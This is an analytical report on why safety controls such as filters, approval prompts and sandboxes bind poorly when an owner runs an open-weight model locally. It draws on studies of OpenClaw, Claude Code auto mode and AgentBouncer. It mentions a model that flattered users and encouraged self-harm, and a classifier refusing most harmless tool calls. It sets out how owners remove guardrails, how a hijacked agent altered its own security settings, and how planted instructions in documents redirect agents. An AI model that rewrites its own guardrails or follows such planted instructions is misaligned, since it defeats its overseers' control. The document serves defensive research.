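# Safety controls on AI systems whose owner holds the model, the runtime and the wrapper

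## What changes when one party controls every layer

An AI safety control is anything that limits what an AI system does, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, training that makes a model decline harmful requests, a rule that a person must approve each payment, or a law with a fine attached. Many of these controls assume a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers and which customers use over a network. The provider runs the filter, so the customer cannot switch it off. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines. A person who does this owns the resulting system and can also choose and change the program that runs the model and the software around it.

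Some owners now control every layer of a capable AI system. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models, and adds that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking skill between leading open-weight models and the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

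### The layers, and who controls them

A model on its own only turns input into output. To do work, it needs other layers, starting with a chip and an operating system. The runtime runs on top of these, loading the model's weights and computing its outputs. The wrapper is the top layer. It passes requests to the model, gives it tools such as email or a web browser, and filters its actions, blocks them or holds them for approval. A guardrail is a part of the wrapper meant for safety. The model, runtime and wrapper together form an agent stack, a system that can take actions.

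| Layer | Hosted model | Model on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Split: the provider runs filters on its servers, the customer runs whatever sits on its own side | Owner |
| Weights | Provider | Owner |
| Runtime | Provider | Owner |
| Operating system | Provider | Owner |
| Chip | Provider, or the cloud company it rents from | Owner, except for keys that the chip's maker built in |

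The maker's keys are the one entry in the right-hand column that the owner did not choose, and hardware-based controls depend on them.

Some arrangements fall between the two columns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their data and code. At the fourth level, customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but they do so through the provider's interface, and the provider keeps the weights. At the fifth level, outsiders can download the weights, which gives them control of the lower layers.

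A hypothetical bookkeeping firm with eight employees runs an agent on a server in its back office. The agent uses a real model, gpt-oss-120b, which is older than the models Hedlin lists. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes. OpenAI trained both models to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that developers define. The firm has defined functions for reading invoices, updating ledgers and sending email.

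### One request on its way through the stack

Someone asks the agent to write to all 340 customers of one of the firm's clients, saying that the client's bank account has changed and giving the new account number. This is routine office work if the account really has changed, but payment fraud if it has not.

The wrapper receives the request first, and an input filter there can stop it before the model runs. If the request passes, the runtime feeds it to the model, and a monitor in the runtime can read the model's internal computations and halt the run. The model may also decline, since OpenAI trained it to refuse a wide range of content. But the wording doesn't show whether this request is honest or fraudulent, and a model that always refused it couldn't help a client who had really changed banks.

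If the model complies, it can only produce a text request for the wrapper to call the email function, which gives the wrapper a second chance to stop the message. An output filter can reject the message, an approval prompt can hold it until an employee agrees, or a sandbox (a confined environment that restricts what the agent can touch) can limit the agent to a short list of addresses. Below the wrapper, the operating system can deny the agent's user account any connection to the mail server.

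Chip-level controls protect other controls and don't act on the request. No one can evaluate an email at that level, but suitable hardware can block a runtime or wrapper from starting if someone has changed its code, or withhold its certification to outsiders.

The last controls that could block the AI system's actions are outside the firm. The firm's mail provider may cap the number of messages per hour, and the customers' banks may check whether the account name matches the account number.

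The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists most of these points as places where a deployer can monitor and intervene: hardware, inputs and outputs, internal computations, the sandbox and human oversight. On the bookkeeping firm's server, the deployer is also the owner, so the firm can edit the software or settings behind every block before the mail company. Some layers take much more effort to change than others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that the filters developers add to the code that runs a model don't change the model's own behaviour. Removing such a filter is easier than fine-tuning a model to be more dangerous, which requires a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

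If the firm had used a hosted model, the model's refusals, the internal monitor and the provider's filters would all run on the provider's servers. The firm could remove only its own approval prompt and sandbox.

### What a developer loses on release

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Users can trivially disable any safety tool outside the model, and they can modify the model itself. The developer cannot take the model back, and because requests no longer pass through a central point, it can no longer check who its users are, watch for misuse or enforce a usage policy.

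Casper and colleagues illustrate that last loss with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which removed the faulty one for every user. OpenAI has no equivalent step for gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when they wrote. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the bookkeeping firm would keep running the old one until somebody there replaced it.

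*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives a fuller list of the controls available to a developer that hosts its model. The developer can monitor usage, impose rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time), detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. When someone else runs a copy of a published model, the developer loses all seven controls "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes one model and hosts another keeps them over the hosted model and over any copy of the published model that it runs itself.

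Developers and their critics agree on this. OpenAI wrote in the model card that after release it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and that some developers and enterprises would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examined which of an existing set of risk-management measures fail once a model is released. The paper is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. They found that customer identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs all fail because each requires the developer to control the interface between user and model.

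The developer can control the model mostly before release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. After release, sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere.

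Customers have also stripped the safety training from hosted models, using the providers' own fine-tuning interfaces. The difference, according to Toh and Jain, is that the provider can detect this and cut the customer off.

To the owner, the same facts look like advantages. AISI lists the benefits of open weights as including a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw, and data that never leaves the premises. Most safety controls are still available, but the owner now operates them. The bookkeeping firm can log its agent's actions, limit its emails, patch it and shut it down, but the developer cannot make the firm do any of these things.

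### When a control binds

A control binds an owner if the owner cannot remove it without losing more than they gain. Removing a control includes weakening a filter until it catches nothing, routing requests around it, and swapping in another model that never had it, since these are as effective as deleting it.

Whether a control binds someone is separate from how well it works. A filter that catches every fraudulent email does not bind an owner who can delete it in a minute. If the filter runs on a provider's server, the customer can't delete it, so even a clumsy one may bind quite firmly, at least until the customer finds an open-weight model that does the job equally well.

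Economics supplies a way to make "a cost worth paying" exact. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. With Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the person's utility function, the expected utility is

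p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, who values a gamble at its average payoff, this reduces to Y − pf. Now let the offence be the removal of a safety control. Write V for the value of removal to the owner, C for what removal costs in labour and equipment, p for the chance of being caught and L for the loss if caught. The income is then V − C, the expected penalty is pL, and the owner gains by removing the control only if V − C − pL is positive. Removal is therefore deterred when

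C + pL > V.

All four quantities must refer to the same period, such as a year. L includes all the owner's potential losses, including fines, damages, and the loss of a professional licence or clients.

In an invented example, removing a control would be worth $5,000 (V) to the bookkeeping firm and would cost it $1,200 (C), and discovery would cost it $1,000,000 (L). If the chance of discovery (p) is 0.1%, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the total expected cost is $2,200, so the firm removes the control and expects to gain $2,800. At 1%, the expected penalty is $10,000 and the total is $11,200, so the firm keeps the control. The decision switches at p = (V − C)/L, which is 0.38% here, or about one chance in 263.

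The firm's decision depended on a difference in p that it might have trouble estimating at all. This is a particular problem for local systems, because release sharply reduces p. On a server that nobody outside can inspect, p is close to zero unless the harm itself exposes the owner. The condition then becomes C > V, meaning the control holds only if removing it is more trouble than it is worth.

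C, the resources an owner needs to remove the safety controls, can also change. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might modify a model into four tiers: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with the computing power of a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An ordinary user working alone might be far from able to remove the controls. But a professional team can remove them once and publish the modified model, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. Any estimate of C that assumes each owner starts from scratch is therefore too high.

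L cannot exceed what the owner has. If the bookkeeping firm is worth $200,000 in all, a million-dollar penalty would in practice cost it only $200,000. At p = 1%, the left-hand side is then $3,200, and the firm removes the control after all.

Raising the penalty and raising the chance of detection by the same percentage have equal effect only on an owner who is neutral about risk. In Becker's model, a person who likes risk responds more to the chance of conviction, while one who dislikes it responds more to the size of the punishment. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in the United States, ranging from homicide to car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more. These crimes are very different from violations involving software settings, so the finding is at most a reason to doubt that heavy fines can make up for a lack of inspection.

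### Four kinds of owner

The condition describes an owner who wants to remove a control and calculates whether doing so is worthwhile. Many owners do neither, and the request to email 340 customers has a different outcome for each.

A hostile owner wants to do what the control prevents. If the bookkeeping firm itself plans to divert the payments, V is the proceeds. If those are $200,000, again an invented figure, then with the original C of $1,200 and L of $1,000,000, the chance of being caught must exceed 19.9% to deter the firm. A 1% chance was enough when removal was worth $5,000, but it is far too low here. Whether a control binds therefore depends on the owner and the owner's motive, and a claim that it "binds" is incomplete without them.

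A careless owner may remove a control without meaning to defraud anyone. For example, someone might turn off an approval prompt because it interrupts the staff forty times a day. V here is only a little saved time, so even a small C can be decisive. A prompt that took half a day's work to remove would probably stay. Guardrails that any determined owner could disable still do some good with careless owners, and Tse and colleagues recommend them as a help against accidental misuse. Carelessness can also weaken or remove a control without anyone deciding to. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, so the firm might weaken its agent's refusals by teaching it the local tax forms. Deterrence can't prevent this, because nobody is weighing V against C.

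When a well-meaning owner keeps the control in place, the risk comes from the agent. The agent may misread a letter and conclude that the client has changed banks, or an outsider may hijack it, for instance by hiding an instruction to email the customers in an invoice that the agent reads. The control then has to stop the agent, but it does not have to bind the owner. Because the agent runs on the same server as its guardrails, it also matters whether the agent has the access needed to change them.

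An owner may also serve other people. Suppose the bookkeeping firm opens the agent to its clients through a website, and the request comes from a client's employee. The firm is now in the same position towards its clients as a hosted provider. It can check identities, keep logs, cap emails and close accounts, and the clients cannot edit anything on its server. Its controls bind them for as long as it keeps those controls in place. But the firm itself may be hostile, careless or well-meaning, and neither the clients nor the 340 customers who would be sending their money to the wrong account can see what happens on the machine.

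## Filters, approval prompts and sandboxes

Every guardrail on the bookkeeping firm's server is a program or a setting that the firm can change. The three main types are filters, approval prompts and sandboxes. Suppose the firm uses OpenClaw, an open-source wrapper that runs on its owner's machine and has versions of all three. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It connects a model to local files, other programs and chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. A long-running process called the gateway receives messages and carries out the model's tool calls.

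### Filters

An input filter checks a request, or a document the agent has just fetched, before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's reply or the action it proposes. Both kinds apply fixed rules or use a classifier (a second model trained or instructed to sort text) to decide whether the text is acceptable, then pass it on, block it or attach a warning. The wrapper's code calls the filter, so the filter runs only while the code includes that call.

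Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that the company runs on its servers for its coding agent, Claude Code. The probe scans web pages, files and tool results for attempts to hijack the agent. If it flags something, the agent receives a warning along with the suspicious text. A probe like this might catch an invoice with a hidden instruction to email a bookkeeping firm's customers.

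A filter that reads text can't detect harmful behavior that the text doesn't reveal. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool that worked as described but also silently deleted a system file. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier, let the attack through when it read only the opening prompt. When it read every tool call, the file survived, but only because the classifier refused 31 of 39 harmless calls and the agent never reached the malicious tool.

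### Approval prompts

*Exec approvals*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes an approval check that covers a command, its arguments and the folder it would run in. OpenClaw compares the command with a policy and an allowlist (a list of permitted commands) and, if the policy calls for it, asks a person to decide. The person can allow the command once, always allow that exact command in that folder, or refuse. If nobody is there to answer, OpenClaw refuses by default. It checks the program file again just before launch and refuses to run it if it has changed since the approval. OpenClaw normally stores the policy in a database file on the machine that runs the commands.

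A fresh installation of OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the developers call "intentional UX" in its *Security trust model*. An owner who wants prompts can choose a "cautious" preset, which runs allowlisted commands and asks about the rest. Another preset blocks all commands. Other agents are stricter by default. An agent from Docker, a company known for software that isolates programs, runs read-only tools freely and asks about everything else. Google's Gemini CLI has four modes, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. They include a read-only mode, one that asks at each tool call, and one that approves file edits automatically but still asks about shell commands.

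An OpenClaw approval card for a message can show the destination, the number of recipients and whether they are outside the organisation, if the tool supplies these facts. An employee of the bookkeeping firm could then see that an email was about to go to 340 people outside the firm. The employee would still have to phone the client to find out whether the client had really changed banks.

A classifier can also approve or block actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and the classifier checks actions that could do more damage. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which lets many harmless actions through. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's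 explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to a person. The classifier is itself a Claude model, so a firm that wanted to keep everything in-house would need a local equivalent, which it would control like the rest of the stack.

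### Sandboxes

A sandbox compares each attempted action, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer, with fixed limits. The action then either succeeds or fails with an error. The operating system's kernel, the core program that all other programs must go through to access files and networks, usually enforces these limits.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* page describes a sandbox that is off by default. If the owner turns it on, the agent's commands run in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system, no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder. The default rules also deny a sandboxed agent the browser, scheduled jobs and the tool that controls the gateway. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker's own sandboxes also restrict network traffic, blocking outgoing connections unless a rule allows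 the destination, and a user can change the rules for each machine.

An agent with no network access can't send email, so the bookkeeping firm has to open a route to its mail server. The fraudulent email can then take the same route as a legitimate one. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) makes the general point that outside content can still manipulate a sandboxed agent into misusing whatever it is permitted to use. The firm can narrow those permissions, for instance by limiting email to a short list of recipients, but each restriction also rules out some legitimate work.

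### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a "reference monitor" for this purpose, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. An implementation has to meet three requirements:

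- **It is always invoked.** If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- **It cannot be tampered with.** Nobody can rely on a check that an attacker has altered.
- **It is small enough to verify.** Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so it failed the requirement that the check always be invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

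The adversary in this design is a malicious user who can write and run programs but doesn't administer the computer. Anderson assumed that other people would guard the machine and identify its users. On the bookkeeping firm's server, the owner does both jobs. If the owner is the adversary, the first requirement fails because the owner can run the same weights in a wrapper that never calls the guardrail. The second fails because the owner can edit the filter, the approval policy and the sandbox settings. Meeting the third wouldn't help, because the owner can switch off even a perfectly verified sandbox.

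The agent is in a weaker position than the owner, and the first two requirements can hold against it. A sandbox comes closest to meeting the first, because no program can open a file or a connection without going through the kernel. Filters and approval prompts cover only what the wrapper sends them. For example, OpenClaw's approvals apply to commands on the host, and its developers call the check on files that a script loads "best-effort".

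Whether the agent can tamper with a guardrail depends on where the guardrail runs and what the agent can write to. IMDA therefore advises owners to keep kill switches, network rules and logging in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or modify. A published flaw in OpenClaw, for example, let a hijacked model with access to the gateway tool make lasting changes to security settings (OSV, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*).

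Almost no current guardrail meets the third requirement, even against the agent. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and nobody can inspect them the way Anderson wanted to inspect instructions. Containers share their host machine's kernel, so IMDA warns that a container alone may not isolate an agent well enough. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website, the project's founder counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The bugs it fixed included sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval process.

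### How well they work when left on

If nobody can verify a guardrail, researchers can still measure how well it works. The largest test of approval prompts covered here comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

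The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. That leaves 110 that both missed, so having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, although people in a paid exercise may tire sooner than someone protecting a client's accounts. Nobody in the study had their own code at stake, so careful owners might block more than 13.6%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to support making auto mode the default. The gap is so large that auto mode would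 probably still outperform an average user, but these are good reasons not to treat 89% as a general catch rate.

The swapped commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, one user's request to "clean up the PR" didn't clearly authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

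Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test hijacking through planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because without it only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models. Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex made a much clearer difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

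Anderson warned that hired attackers can reveal flaws in this sort of test, but if they find none, the state of the system's security is unknown. For example, if 4% of all possible scenarios would succeed, a random set of 72 would still contain no successful one about one time in twenty.

AgentBouncer, a program by Joos and Pradel, is closer to Anderson's monitor. It holds each system call (a program's request to the kernel) until it has decided whether to allow it. A list of 60 rules approves routine requests. For most others, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The agent's tools run in a separate container, so they can't modify AgentBouncer. Joos and Pradel tested it with 340 attacks, made by combining 85 attack goals with four routes of attack, such as planted instructions and malicious tools. AgentBouncer reduced the number that succeeded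 from 338 to 36. The agent completed its ordinary coding tasks about as often as before, but on average each task took 47 seconds longer and cost a third of a cent more.

Most of the rival defences tested alongside AgentBouncer let between 29% and 84% of attacks succeed. One rival stopped attacks about as well as AgentBouncer, but with it in place the agent could finish only about 1% of its ordinary tasks. A block rate is therefore of little use without the agent's task completion rate, especially if the owner can turn the guardrail off when it gets in the way.

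### What OpenClaw ships with

OpenClaw's *Security* page says that the software "ships with conservative defaults", while IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default". Both descriptions are fair, because they concern different things. OpenClaw is fairly strict about who may talk to the agent. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message, and group chats need the owner's permission. OpenClaw also wraps untrusted content before it reaches the model and includes a command that audits the settings.

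It is much looser about what the agent may do once someone has got through. With no sandbox and no approval prompts, the agent has the same access as the user account that installed it, including to stored passwords and keys. The bookkeeping firm would have to turn on the sandbox, choose the stricter approval preset, and give the agent its own accounts with as little access as possible. IMDA recommends further steps, including a proxy that checks outgoing connections and a permanent place for the logs, which by default go to a folder that the computer clears at each restart. It also advises against using the open-source version in systems that handle sensitive data, which would include a bookkeeping firm's.

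These defaults matter in a dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw's founder objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get with the default settings. But according to OpenClaw's current documentation, agents do run without a sandbox by default and can execute commands without approval.

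### What a removable guardrail is worth

None of these guardrails constrains a hostile owner, who can remove them in a few minutes on a server that nobody else inspects. Such an owner may not even need to remove them, because their designers took the owner's wishes as the standard for what to allow. OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as guardrails for "operator intent" and treat anyone who can edit the configuration as a trusted operator. Joos and Pradel assume that the user submits a legitimate task. Auto mode's classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, and the bookkeeping firm's director authorises the fraudulent email by ordering it.

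A guardrail that the owner can remove can still be useful if the owner isn't the one it has to stop. In the AgentBouncer experiments, the attacker was an outsider, and the number of successful attacks fell from 338 to 36 even though the machine's owner could have switched the program off at any time. A well-meaning owner has no reason to switch off a guardrail, so the important questions for this owner are whether the agent can change it and how often it misses something it should block.

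When an owner is careless, much depends on the developer's default settings. An owner who never opens the settings will have a sandbox only if it is on by default. An owner who opens them may still get them wrong. OpenClaw's permissions apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence, and according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), users may weaken a protection without noticing.

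An approval prompt can also fail while it stays on, because after fifty interruptions a careless owner approves nearly everything. Many users of Claude Code have loosened its prompts or bypassed them altogether. A rough calculation shows how much a less annoying guardrail could help. If a share k of owners keep a guardrail and it blocks a share b of dangerous commands, it stops k × b of the total, assuming that owners who keep it and owners who drop it face equally many. If everyone kept an approval prompt and caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate, it would stop 13.6% of them. An automated check that blocks 89% does better once more than about 15% of owners keep it. The assumption of equal exposure is generous, since the owners who drop guardrails probably include those who take the most risks, but 15% is far enough below full adoption to leave a large margin for error.

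An owner who serves other people can use all three guardrails to restrict what those people can do, but must first change how OpenClaw is set up. Its developers built it for one trusted person or team per gateway. Everyone who can message an agent can use its powers, and by default an unsandboxed agent can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway. To open the agent to its clients, the bookkeeping firm therefore needs a separate gateway for each one, preferably under a separate account on the server or on a separate machine.

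## How often safeguards are switched off or removed

Nobody appears to have published a count of open-source agent stacks whose owners have removed the guardrails. A researcher could check a project's forks (copies of its code that other people have changed) to see which still contain the original's filters, approval checks and sandbox. This would reveal little about use, because some forks may have no users and a single private copy may run on a thousand machines. Counting installations would be better, but it would require inspecting machines whose owners have no duty to allow it.

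Researchers have counted other things instead, such as saved permissions, settings files, servers open to the internet and models on a download site. The quantity of interest is a fraction. For a given guardrail,

r = (installations that had the guardrail and no longer do) ÷ (installations that had it).

Every published figure either lacks part of this fraction or comes from people who may not resemble the owners of local systems. Together, though, the figures suggest that many agents lack guardrails because nobody ever turned them on, and r does not count these cases.

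### Approval prompts switched off

The best data on how often people switch off a guardrail come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for a shell command.

The 62% and 25% figures don't measure how many people work without prompts. The 62% includes anyone who clicked the box even once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who start more sessions count for more. For example, if a tenth of users always skipped the checks and each started three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for 25% of all sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of these people had first put the agent in a sandbox, and so still had one guardrail after removing another.

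A user can also avoid prompts by writing a rule that answers them in advance. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent in practice. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, 48% had in effect turned the prompts off; otherwise, about 24% had.

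These users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and involve larger decisions, so users probably click through permission requests more because there are so many small ones than because they don't care what the agent does.

Even frequent removal of a safeguard does limited damage if the safeguard is weak. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people at an approval prompt stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If dangerous commands are spread evenly over sessions, skipping the prompts in a quarter of sessions lets through an extra 3.4% of all dangerous commands (0.25 × 13.6%). Skipping a check that stops 89% of them in the same share of sessions would let through an extra 22%.

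The June figures are out of date in one respect. On 14 August Anthropic began starting new sessions on most individual and team plans in auto mode, unless the user had set a different default. Auto mode also ignores any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so someone who had turned off the prompts for Python in June may have had more protection in September without changing any settings. The saved rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

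UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. These files store the rules that Claude Code offers to save when a user keeps approving similar commands. Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, 21.3% let it exchange data with any web address through a common download program, and 19.7% let it send code changes to an online repository. Only 1.1% (about 200 files) contained any rule forbidding something.

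A project with no prohibitions still has some protection, because an action that no rule mentions triggers a prompt. The 1.1% is therefore less alarming than it looks. The 22.2% matters more, because those users had given up the prompt for an action they might not be able to undo.

UpGuard's sample has biases in different directions. It includes no permissions from people who answer every prompt by hand and save nothing, which inflates the share of loose settings. Developers normally keep this kind of file out of public repositories, so those in the sample may be less careful than average or may just be working on hobby projects. UpGuard counts each file as a user, although one person with ten projects may have ten files. Companies can also forbid actions through central settings stored outside the project's folder, so the true share of users with some prohibition is probably above 1.1%.

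Both sets of figures concern a commercial program whose model stays on Anthropic's servers. If a user turns off every prompt, Anthropic can still watch for misuse and close the account. On the bookkeeping firm's server, the approval prompt may be the only check before the model sends 340 emails. The figures are evidence of how people treat a prompt they can switch off. There is little reason to think a bookkeeper would be more patient than a programmer with forty interruptions a day, though a bookkeeper might be less likely to know how to turn them off.

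### Guardrails that were never there

An owner can remove a sandbox only if the software has one. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined which safeguards developers supply in 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (a form of bookmark) on GitHub in May 2026. They read the code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded a safeguard only when they could point to a file that contained it.

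Of the 157 projects, 148 allowed the agent to run commands. Of those 148, 11 (7.4%) had no approval or authorisation control and 45 (30.4%) had no form of sandboxing.

The 92.6% is generous because the category covers more than approval prompts, including a login check on one project's programming interface. Dai and colleagues also recorded only whether a mechanism existed, not whether it worked or whether anyone used it. The projects' own tests provide little reassurance, since 95 of the 157 projects had security-related tests but only eight tested what happens when someone tries to hijack or manipulate the model. An owner can also put an agent in a container even if its developers didn't supply one, so 30.4% is not the share of agents that run without a sandbox. The sample favours popular projects and coding agents, and smaller projects may well have fewer safeguards.

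Developers who supply controls leave much of the work to the owner, who has to write down what the agent may do. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories for such limits and found that only 846 contained any configuration for an AI agent. Of the 6,145 agent configuration files in those repositories, 31 (0.5%) declared limits on the agent's permissions. By comparison, a third of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, declared permission limits.

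Madatha treats the 0.5% as indicative only. The search program found 37 limits, but 6 were false matches, and it could easily have missed others because agent files have no standard way of writing a limit. The survey's result on copying is more reliable. About 10% of all the configuration files it tracked, for agents and GitHub Actions together, were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, even after adjusting for forks. Anyone who copies a popular file that lacks limits therefore ends up without them too.

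Many owners write rules for their agents in ordinary sentences that only the model reads. Claude Code takes such instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 of these files from GitHub and used a language model to pick out 870 passages about security and judge whether Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce each rule in full without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%), and by the loosest, about 16% did.

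A permission rule can enforce one of Yan's examples, an instruction not to run a particular command, by blocking that command by name. The built-in controls can't enforce an instruction never to commit passwords or tokens to the code, because they can recognise commands and file locations but can't tell whether the content includes a secret. The bookkeeping firm might write "never tell customers about a change of bank account until someone has phoned the client". No permission rule can express that, though the firm could require approval for every email. A director who reads the instruction in the file may still believe that the firm has a safeguard.

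Yan measured whether Claude Code had a suitable built-in control for each rule, but not whether the owner had turned it on. The share of rules that those controls enforce must therefore be lower than the share with a match, although some teams write their own checks for the rest. Yan's search also found only about two thirds of the security rules that a person found by reading whole files, and nobody knows whether the missing third would have matched controls more or less often.

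### What a normal OpenClaw installation looks like

*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between OpenClaw agents, includes the nearest thing to a direct count for an open-source stack. On 27 April 2026, the researchers collected every OpenClaw settings file they could find through GitHub's public index. They found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 remained after they removed duplicates and files their program couldn't read. None of the 82 turned on the sandbox, three restricted which commands the agent could run, and 51 required some form of authentication from anyone connecting to the gateway.

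Nearly half of the original 104 files were templates that perhaps nobody runs. The 36 backups are more useful because they came from real installations. None of these had a sandbox or a limit on commands, but 29 (80.6%) had authentication. The owners, or the setup process they followed, had restricted who could access the agent but not what it could do, which matches OpenClaw's defaults.

A result of zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.7% if the sample is random, but publicly posted files are not a random sample. The researchers also looked for the sandbox setting under only one heading in the file, so they would have missed an owner who had turned it on somewhere else.

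A sandbox may also be running even if the settings file doesn't mention it. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, since about the start of April 2026 OpenClaw has automatically run commands in a sandbox when the owner hasn't configured anything and the machine has the necessary software. But OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as off by default. The developers are the better authority on their own program, but the disagreement is a good reason to examine running machines rather than settings files.

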